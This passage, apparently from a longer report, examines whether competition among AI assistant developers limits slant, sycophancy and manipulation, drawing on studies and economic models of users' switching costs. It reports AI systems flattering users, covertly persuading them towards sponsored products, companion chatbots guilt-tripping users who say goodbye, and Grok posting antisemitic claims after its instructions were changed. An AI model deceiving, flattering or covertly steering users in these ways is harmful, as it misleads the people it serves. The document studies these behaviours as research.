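But whether a rule against harm leans left depends on which harms someone decides to count. A person who thinks that abortion kills a child, or that leaving a parent in the care of strangers is a serious wrong, also wants to prevent harm. Hagendorff's remark about loyalty and authority supports this objection, because a developer could add both to its rules. Honesty resolves fewer political disputes than he suggests, since those over abortion or school vouchers are largely about values. An honest model will also contradict people on the left when the evidence is against them.

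The data also don't suggest that the lean is unavoidable. In Stray and colleagues' study, telling GPT to present both sides almost closed the gap in approval without requiring it to lie or to help anyone do harm. Hagendorff accepts that many studies of political bias use poor methods, and that models' leanings vary with topic and wording. He thinks the number of studies that agree makes up for this, but studies with the same flaw can all be wrong in the same direction. His argument works better as an account of why developers who define harm in similar ways get similar models. That account fits Kirgis's finding that models put more weight on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, than Americans do.

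### Rules that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their assistants should handle contested questions, such as whether abortion is wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should give balanced information in neutral language and generally keep its opinion to itself. If asked, it can decline to share its opinion while acknowledging that it has one. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec directs models to describe the significant positions fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence. Both companies let users ask for the strongest case for one side, and both compare the assistant's role to that of a judge or mediator.

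Both companies have chosen reticence on the most divisive moral questions, so a user who asked Claude and OpenAI's assistant about abortion could expect similar surveys of the arguments. The companies' documents differ more in method. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgment, while OpenAI gives more specific rules and worked examples. This may lead to different behaviour in cases that neither company foresaw.

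### Owners and governments

An owner can change an assistant's values much faster by editing its instructions than by retraining it. *Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) describes two episodes at Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claims. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In June, Musk said he was unhappy with Grok and promised an upgrade. In early July, xAI added instructions to treat the established media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic claims and praised Hitler. Musk said the model had been too eager to please users who were manipulating it.

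Kreuder also cites reports that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Competition did supply a different assistant, but its differences followed its owner's wishes, and a user who switched to Grok for its values in April would have found them changed by July. The owner's control also had limits, since Grok's default answers in Stray and colleagues' study still pleased liberals more on some issues.

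Government rules can make one country's assistants differ from another's. China's rules of August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Models must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set they should answer. These requirements make Chinese assistants more alike while setting them apart from American ones on politics.

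The July 2025 US order on "woke AI" directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers shouldn't build into them. Developers remain free to sell other models to the public. But if maintaining two versions is expensive, a company may sell everyone the version that suits its largest customer, and its rivals have the same incentive.

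### Assistants for a faith, a party or a country

Some products are designed to differ from the major assistants. Magisterium AI answers questions from the documents of the Catholic Church, the social network Gab offers an assistant for the American right, and Swiss public universities have built an open-weight model called Apertus. Few makers of such products publish user numbers. Bible Chat, a Christian app, had passed 30 million downloads by September 2025, according to the New York Times. Even if everyone who downloaded it used it every month, which is very unlikely, its audience would be under 3% of ChatGPT's 1.11 billion monthly users.

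Chinese assistants reach far more people. The research firm QuestMobile counted over 150 million monthly Doubao users in the second half of 2025. But people mostly use Doubao as a general tool, and China blocks ChatGPT, so Doubao's popularity isn't evidence that they prefer its values.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model is a cheaper way to build a specialist assistant. A church or a trade union could afford the few thousand training pairs that changed Llama's stance on immigration. But the model's other values may not change, and Christian and colleagues argue that choosing which model to build on is itself a choice of values.

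### Whether more suppliers would bring more variety

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models learned less about people's differing values from datasets of answers from 21 models than from a dataset of answers from one model instructed to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The instruction raised the share of sets of responses that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting reliably increases the variety of models' answers.

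The 15% figure can be used to estimate roughly how much a user gains by trying more assistants. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4% (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). A user who asked ten such assistants would then have about a one-in-three chance of getting a traditional answer (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The real chance is probably lower, because the models tend to avoid traditional answers to the same requests. Asking one assistant for four different answers would produce a traditional one 60% of the time. New suppliers would therefore add little if they trained their models the same way as existing ones.

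A new supplier might have a reason to train differently, though. The economist Peter Steiner studied a similar problem in American radio in 1952. He showed that competing stations will all broadcast the most popular kind of programme as long as a share of its audience is bigger than the whole audience for any other kind. Suppose five assistants all serve the majority on some question and divide its users equally. One would gain users by switching to the minority only if the minority made up more than a sixth of all users. With ten assistants, the threshold falls to an eleventh.

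On this reasoning, more suppliers eventually bring more variety, and a 40% minority should already have its own assistant. It doesn't have one, probably because people choose assistants mainly for their abilities, price and convenience. Someone in the minority on caring for parents may be in the majority on most other questions, so the 40% don't form a group that a company could serve. Religious and national communities come closer to being one, and a church that fine-tunes an open-weight model can afford to serve far fewer people than a company that trains its own model.

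## What users can see and what they reward

The risk of losing users restrains a developer only over things that users notice and dislike, and some users who notice a slant will like it. The case for competition as a check therefore depends on how much of an assistant's influence users can detect and which kinds of answers win their business.

### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Someone buying a table can inspect it before paying, which makes it a search good. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because the diner finds out how good it is by eating it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs well, but not whether it needed the new part the mechanic charged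 for.

An assistant combines all three kinds of good. Its price is easy to check in advance, and a programmer soon finds out whether its code runs, but its moral advice is close to a credence good. If the woman leaves her job to care for her father and feels at peace two years later, she still can't know whether staying would have been better. A second mechanic could settle the driver's question by examining the old part, but two wise friends who knew all the facts might still disagree about what the woman owed her father.

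She does get some feedback, since debt or lasting regret would suggest the advice was bad. Advice with a quick result, such as how to word an apology, is closer to an experience good.

Competition alone does little to improve quality in credence markets, at least in the laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran an experiment with 936 participants in which sellers knew what treatment each buyer needed and buyers didn't. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for inadequate treatment. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect. Liability works for botched repairs, but a court seems very unlikely to hold a developer liable for the order in which its assistant listed two considerations.

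### Influence that goes unnoticed

Several experiments have measured how often people notice that an assistant is influencing them. In an early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

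Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on that study, and his colleagues have since repeated the exercise with over 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that attitudes moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people shown the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the researchers told some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, and that neither warning helped.

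Warnings seem to work in some circumstances. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment that warned Republicans of a left-wing bias in language models and Democrats of a right-wing one, and reports that the perceived bias made the model less persuasive. These warnings may have worked because they told people the model leaned against their own party, which gave them a reason to resist and showed them which way to correct. This somewhat supports the idea that journalists and rivals can protect users by publicising slants. But the two groups received opposite warnings about the same technology, so an assistant's reputation can weaken its influence whether or not the reputation is accurate.

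Noticing a slant may not protect a user either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget. After exchanging about five messages with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one talked more about safety and the liberal one more about fairness.

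In that experiment, 54% of the people who talked to a biased version recognised the bias, although some of them might have called any political chatbot biased. They were swayed about as much as those who hadn't recognised it. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest protective effect, and users who recognise a slant can at least leave. People may also misjudge how much an assistant has influenced them. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students using a gender-biased writing assistant were nearly four times as likely to recommend a stereotypical job for the person they were writing about as students using a neutral one. Yet the students with the biased assistant rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower, at 3.50 on a five-point scale against 3.71.

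*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most commercially realistic experiment. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

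| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

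The warning and labels made participants more likely to detect the persuasion but didn't significantly reduce its effect. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker and much harder to detect. Judging from the scores, about 10% of participants suspected some bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, compared with 14.6% when it persuaded covertly. Covert persuasion moved about 14 more people in every 100 to a sponsored book but made only about 5 more suspicious.

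Describing the other books unfavorably was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored ones. The chatbots added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. Users would find this hard to detect in a single conversation, because they never see the warmer description the other books might have had. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Switching to a rival would protect a user only if the rival's developer had given its model different instructions.

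These experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary assistant influences its users, since the researchers biased the assistants on purpose and measured most effects within minutes. An accidental emphasis would presumably affect each person less. It would also be harder to notice than most of these biases, which the majority of participants in several of the experiments missed.

### What people see when they compare answers

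People can detect a slant when they see rival answers side by side. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived a left-wing lean in nearly all the models' answers, according to Stanford's business school, where Hall works. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

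The study also offers some evidence for the competition argument. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, so a developer could win some customers by reducing a slant. But stated interest is weaker evidence than switching assistants, and ChatGPT kept its large lead even though participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted.

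Perceived slant also differs from actual slant, because an accurate answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it. Telling the models to be neutral made them more ambivalent. Ambivalence is appropriate on the morality of abortion, but a developer would make its assistant worse by making it ambivalent about vaccine safety to look fair.

### A standard that moves with the user

An assistant that changes a user's values also changes the test by which she judges it. Collina and colleagues' theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that her aims stay fixed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the distance between the woman's values and her assistant's is 10 on some scale, and that she would leave over any gap above 6 if she noticed it. She doesn't notice it at first. Each month of advice closes the gap by 5%, because her values drift towards the assistant's, so after t months it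 is

10 × 0.95ᵗ.

The gap falls below 6 after about ten months (10 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 5.99). If she has a 5% chance each month of noticing how the assistant ranks duty and career, the chance that she notices in time is about 40%. If she notices later, she no longer minds enough to leave, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Her family and friends may pull her back. If they restore 5% of the lost distance each month, the gap shrinks towards 5 and takes about fifteen months to fall below 6. If they restore 10%, it never falls below about 6.7, and she would still leave if she noticed. On these assumptions, people with few other sources of advice are the most exposed.

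Nobody has measured such a rate for moral values, and the nearest evidence concerns simpler judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and working with a biased system made their own judgments more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging questions of filial duty, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens over a year.

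It isn't always bad when a user's values move closer to an assistant's. A man who talks to an assistant for a year may become less contemptuous of his neighbours. But a user who has learned something and one who has merely drifted look the same in the developer's figures, because both stay. Users can keep some record of their earlier standards. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, and the woman could write down what she believes she owes her father before she asks.

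### Rival newspapers and their readers

Even a user with fixed values and sharp eyes may reward a slant. Economists studied this problem in newspapers before assistants existed. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers dislike slant as such but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Let d be the truth, b the reader's belief and s the slant, so that the paper reports d + s. Her total displeasure is

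χs² + φ(d + s − b)²,

where χ is how much she minds slant and φ how much she minds contradiction. The slant that displeases her least is

s = φ(b − d) / (χ + φ).

If the truth is 0 and a reader believes it is 10, the best-selling report is 5 when she dislikes inaccuracy and contradiction equally, and 7.5 when she dislikes contradiction three times as much. When all readers share a belief, competition lowers newspaper prices but doesn't change this slant. When readers disagree, two rival papers move apart, each slanting towards its own side. A conscientious person who reads both can still get close to the truth, because the slants are opposed.

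That last benefit may not carry over to assistants, because an assistant with a memory can tailor its answers to each user, while a newspaper prints the same edition for all its readers. In Collina and colleagues' personalised game, private offers helped users because developers competed to inform them. But if users prefer agreement, tailoring helps each developer supply it. A conservative who consults two assistants that both know his politics may get two answers slanted the same way, and comparing them would then not cancel out the slant.

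Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offered a more hopeful account in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want the truth but don't know which sources are reliable, so they reasonably treat agreement with what they already believe as a sign of quality. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a claim is true, and thinks her assistant is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. If the assistant confirms the claim, her confidence that it is always right rises from 50% to 62%. If it contradicts the claim, her confidence falls to 29%. A developer that cares about its reputation is therefore tempted to have the assistant agree with her even when the developer knows she is wrong.

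Later feedback changes the incentive. If she discovers that the claim was false, her confidence in an assistant that contradicted her rises to 67%, and one that agreed with her loses all credibility. With these numbers, if she takes each answer at face value, honesty is better for the developer's reputation when she has more than about a one-in-three chance of finding out. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that competition makes discovery more likely, since a rival may report the truth.

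Their model fits questions on which users soon get clear feedback. A programmer learns within minutes that the code fails, and a taxpayer eventually hears from the tax office if the advice was wrong. It also fits public failures, such as a false claim about a politician that journalists can check. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model better fits moral advice and quarrels in which the user wants to hear that she was right. Such questions produce little later feedback, and rivals can't correct an answer they never see. The same assistant can therefore face strong pressure to be accurate about tax and to be agreeable about family.

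Gentzkow and Shapiro also studied real American newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) and found that readers' politics explained far more of the variation in slant than owners' identity did. Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, wonders whether models with differing politics will form a healthy competitive system or one that billionaires control. The newspaper evidence suggests that customers matter more than owners, although Grok's changes in 2025 show that an owner can still intervene directly.

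### Why agreement wins

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Joshi (2024) wrote in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* that when she asks an assistant whether God exists, its business incentive is to give the one answer she paid for.

Later evidence supports her. In March 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of 11 models by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which The Transmitter discusses. The models affirmed users nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted sycophantic replies more, were more likely to return to the assistant that gave them, and often described it as objective. Those who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic model also became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. A developer offering a more honest assistant would lose these users. The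 other person in the quarrel is also harmed, but isn't the customer and so can't put pressure on the developer by leaving.

People can prefer AI-assisted text even when they object to its faults. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers thought the writers who had used AI were more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers used their data to train reward models against the distortions, users accepted the resulting text less often. A developer that corrected the distortions would therefore risk losing customers to competitors that didn't.

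On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse plainly bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. People who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

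The episode supports the weak conclusion that competition and public criticism limit abuse. The flattery was so crude that users mocked it publicly, and OpenAI acted within days. But users' own ratings had helped produce it, and a milder version might have scored just as well in tests without provoking complaints.

Developers don't all pander in the same way, however. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system went along with the user. On abortion they diverged:

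- GPT took a position and matched it to each user's politics.
- Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone.
- Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, without moving towards their views.
- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user. Developers can therefore prevent a system from agreeing with users on particular subjects, even when its training rewards agreement. Several developers have their systems refuse to answer some questions, even though some users want an answer. Developers can also change these policies without notice. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion while continuing to accommodate conservatives.

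Users may not realise that an assistant is adapting to them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with Republican and Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programmes, then asked about other subjects in new conversations. The Republican account got more answers mentioning "economy" and "local", and the Democratic account got more mentioning "democracy" and "global". This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o, but it illustrates another reason users may not notice slant. Two friends who compare answers can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the question, chance or what ChatGPT has stored about each of them.

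Competition could also make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou used messages that had beaten rival ones to train small Qwen and Llama models to win over simulated audiences in three settings.

| Setting | Gain from training | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
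| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The audiences were language models playing human characters. The percentages are relative increases, so the last one partly reflects a low starting point. The simulated audiences never found out which claims were false. Real customers sometimes do, and on Gentzkow and Shapiro's account that would restrain the sellers. El and Zou's result is therefore most relevant to advice where false claims go undiscovered.

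### Attention and advertising

Some companies earn more the longer people stay in a conversation. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?*, the apps used an emotionally manipulative tactic in more than 37% of these farewells, and five of the six apps did this. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some tempted the user with a reward such as a selfie, and some ignored the goodbye.

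The tactics raised engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made some participants angry or uneasy, and De Freitas warned that the more aggressive tactics could drive users away. So user exit may limit the crudest tactics, but it would do less to limit replies that are a little warmer and end with a question. Attachment also makes leaving harder. General assistants aren't companion apps, and these figures don't show that ChatGPT or Claude uses these tactics, but a developer that sells advertising has a similar reason to prolong conversations.

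OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users in February 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Altman had earlier called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". Google also carries advertising in its AI products, while Anthropic keeps Claude free of it (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, 2026). Users who dislike advertising can therefore switch to Claude.

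In that paper's model, heavy advertising drives users away. For each question, a developer chooses between an answer with advertising, which earns money immediately, and one without, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing advertisements brought in more revenue early on but left fewer active users and subscribers. When rivals were better, the most profitable policy showed fewer advertisements. However, the model assumes that seeing advertisements makes people leave, so the simulation doesn't test whether it does.

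Field evidence from another industry supports the assumption. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard on the internet radio service Pandora. Over 21 months, listeners who heard more ads spent less time listening, were less likely to use the service at all, and were more likely to pay for the ad-free version. The effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown, so a developer that judged its advertising by one month's figures would underestimate how many users it was losing.

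Unlike radio listeners, who can hear every advertisement, chatbot users may not notice when a sponsor influences an answer. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. The share who kept them fell by only about 5 percentage points after the researchers explained what had happened. Competition can therefore punish a developer for showing too many advertisements but have little effect on one that lets sponsors influence the answers. OpenAI has promised not to do that, but its users can't verify the promise by reading their own conversations. Subscriptions remove the sponsor and the reason to prolong a conversation, but a subscriber who renews because her assistant always takes her side still rewards the developer for making it agree with her.

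## What it costs to leave an assistant

A user who has noticed a slant and minds it may still stay, because changing assistants costs her something. Suppose a rival would serve her better by an amount g each month, and she expects that advantage to last T months. If changing costs her S, once, she leaves when

gT > S.

Her present developer can therefore depart from what she wants by up to S/T a month without losing her.

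Switching assistants would take the woman deciding whether to resign and care for her father a weekend of explaining herself and learning a new product. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she would pay $120 to avoid that. If she expects the rival to stay better for two years, her developer has a margin of $5 a month. It can give her answers that are worse by her own standards without losing her, as long as she would pay less than $5 a month to correct them. If she expects the rival's advantage to last only six months, the margin rises to $20 a month. A short-lived advantage is a realistic expectation, since developers often overtake one another and a rival can change its assistant's values as quickly as xAI changed Grok's.

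Multi-homing, which means using two or more assistants in the same period, lowers S. If she already uses Gemini for recipes, she has an account and knows how to use it. Moving everything else might then cost her $48, which would cut the margin to $2 a month. She can also keep using ChatGPT and ask Gemini only this one question, after spending ten minutes describing her father, her job and her sister.

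The margin can grow while she stays. If each month of use adds $5 to S, her developer's margin starts at about 20 cents and reaches $5 after two years. The economist Paul Klemperer found the same pattern in prices: firms are tempted to charge locked-in customers more, but compete harder for new ones. A developer that must give everybody the same assistant therefore has reason not to use its margin while many of its users are new, but one that personalises its answers could try to attract new users and neglect the rest.

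All this concerns departures that she notices, since a slant she never sees adds nothing to g as she reckons it.

### What makes up the cost

Much of what makes an assistant hard to leave is stored context. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten people in their twenties for four days, all regular users of at least two assistants. Four sometimes stuck with a familiar assistant because explaining their background to another seemed like more effort than a better answer was worth. One, a wildlife photographer who used Gemini for his hobby, said he could spend a whole day getting Claude to understand him, but that this was "just too annoying". He already used Claude for other things, so having access to a rival had not removed the effort of switching.

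Long-term memory makes an assistant both more useful and harder to leave, and users want it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked active users what they most wished their assistant had. Long-term memory came second, after image and video generation.

Users who switch assistants also give up some privacy if they repeat a private story to a second company. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and had them choose between hypothetical plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and more for sensitive tasks.

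People also can't easily judge a rival assistant before using it. Among those in Zou's survey who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Part of that gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trust. But if part of it comes from experience with Claude, non-users are underestimating what they would gain by trying it.

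Habit is hard to separate from preference. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who started with another assistant rated it 2.82. They suggest that a first assistant sets the standard for later ones. But the people who started elsewhere may have wanted something different, and some who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had presumably already stopped using it.

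Some users don't treat a bad answer as a reason to leave. Three of the ten people in Pyo and colleagues' study tended to blame their own instructions, and one compared an unhappy user to a bad driver who complains about his Tesla. That attitude makes sense for a graduate student debugging a prompt. If the woman shared it, she would rewrite her question about her father several times before suspecting the assistant.

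Software teams can change models with very little technical work. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, found that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of its launch and then declines with a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. Much of this switching may not be exit in Hirschman's sense, because a team that replaces an older Claude model with a newer one is still Anthropic's customer. On OpenRouter, a similar marketplace, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers. The two findings are compatible, since an application can use one model at a time and still replace it often.

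Switching providers during a long-running task can cost extra, because a provider can keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, and charge the customer much less to continue it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) to a DeepSeek model that had a cached copy and to an Alibaba model that did not. Switching to Alibaba cost 1,225% to 2,529% more than continuing with DeepSeek. But once DeepSeek's cache was gone, sending the history to Alibaba was 44–47% cheaper than resending it to DeepSeek. The sums are also small. At the prices in the paper, Alibaba would charge about three US cents to read the longest history. A customer whose agent rereads its history hundreds of times a day would notice the difference, but someone chatting on a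 fixed monthly plan would not.

The larger burden for ordinary users is probably reconnecting their services to a new assistant. An assistant that reads someone's email, fills her calendar and orders her father's prescriptions needs her permission for each service, and she will have to grant those permissions again if she switches.

Users who leave an assistant may also lose a persona they have grown fond of, and no amount of setup will reproduce its voice or manner elsewhere. Some ChatGPT users grieved when they lost GPT-4o, which suggests that this loss can be large. The makers of companion apps that urge users to stay when they say goodbye are trying to make leaving harder still.

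Employers and schools choose the assistant for many people. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people with paid Copilot plans paid for them themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. An office worker can't cancel her company's contract, and the company probably compared suppliers on security and price without considering how each assistant ranks duty and career. She can use another assistant at home, but PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* argues that people who spend hours a day with one assistant at work will think a second one isn't worth the effort.

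Few people stay with an assistant because of the cost of switching. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), or roughly 4.5% of ChatGPT's monthly users. Subscribers who switch can usually find a rival plan at a similar price, so price mainly discourages people from keeping two assistants. One of KBIA's interviewees pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together. Another, who had never tried the free version of ChatGPT, asked it whether his subscription was worthwhile, and it advised him to keep it.

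Users' reactions to a price rise give a rough idea of the margin S/T. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price of their plan rose 25%, or $5 on a $20 plan. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 65% would keep their plan or move to a cheaper ChatGPT plan, and the remaining 14.5% would give up AI tools. For most of them, $5 a month did not outweigh the trouble of switching and whatever they thought they would lose. The question was hypothetical, though, and the price increase was obvious.

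### Using two assistants for different things

Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, arguing that a rival is only a browser tab away. Their main evidence is that 82.4% of their 170 respondents had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. They recruited largely through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used AI daily, but Zou found a similar pattern in a sample weighted to represent American users. The shares of that sample who had used each of eight assistants in the past month add up to 292%, so the average person had used almost three.

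The figures shrink as the definition gets stricter.

| What counts as using more than one | Share | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Used two or more in six months (Awan and colleagues) | 82.4% | Active users, late 2025 |
| Have ever tried a second assistant (Zou) | about 80% | US users, June 2026 |
| Prefer different assistants for different kinds of task (Zou) | about 43% | US users, June 2026 |

Even the 43% may be getting their moral advice from a single developer. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks, although only 7% of users relied on it overall. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about family troubles is multi-homing, but she gets family advice only from ChatGPT. Several participants in Pyo and colleagues' study gave one assistant's answer to another, mostly to catch errors in their work, and one liked to have Claude and ChatGPT debate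 until they reached a compromise. A graduate student in the same study kept one assistant for professional work and never asked it for personal advice because she thought that would be a waste of time.

Having a second assistant still makes it easier to switch later, which somewhat restrains the first one's developer. But people don't always leave when leaving is easy. In Zou's survey, those who relied mainly on Gemini reported the lowest switching costs of any group (2.9 out of 5), yet were the least likely to spread their tasks across assistants.

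### How many paying customers leave

Payment records have an advantage over surveys because they show what people did. In October 2026 the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao released a working paper based on the card payments of 82 million American consumers. They estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Switching rose around major model releases.

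Other figures suggest that subscribers are more loyal. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, found that 80.4% of people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. In January 2025, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* gave an estimate, taken from the Wall Street Journal, of 71% after six months. If people left at a steady rate, the card data would mean that developers lose 6% to 13% of subscribers a month, compared with 3.6% and 5.5% for the other two figures.

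The estimates probably differ partly because the sources followed different groups of people. YipitData started with everyone subscribed on one day, including many long-time subscribers. Suppose half of all new subscribers quit after a month and the other half stay for years. Only half of new subscribers would remain after a year, but most people subscribed on any given day would be long-term subscribers, and nearly all of those would still be subscribed a year later. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations. The card estimate covers four companies, and OpenAI may be among the best of them at keeping customers.

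Even the lowest retention figure is weak evidence that users escape a developer's influence. Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus and switches to the free version costs OpenAI $20 a month but still gets her advice from the same company. Market Business News notes that card records can't show why a customer chose a service or whether they also used a free account elsewhere. Paying customers are also a small minority. In April 2026, 2.9% of the consumers in the data paid for any of these services, and Bank of America Institute puts the figure at around 3% of the bank's households.

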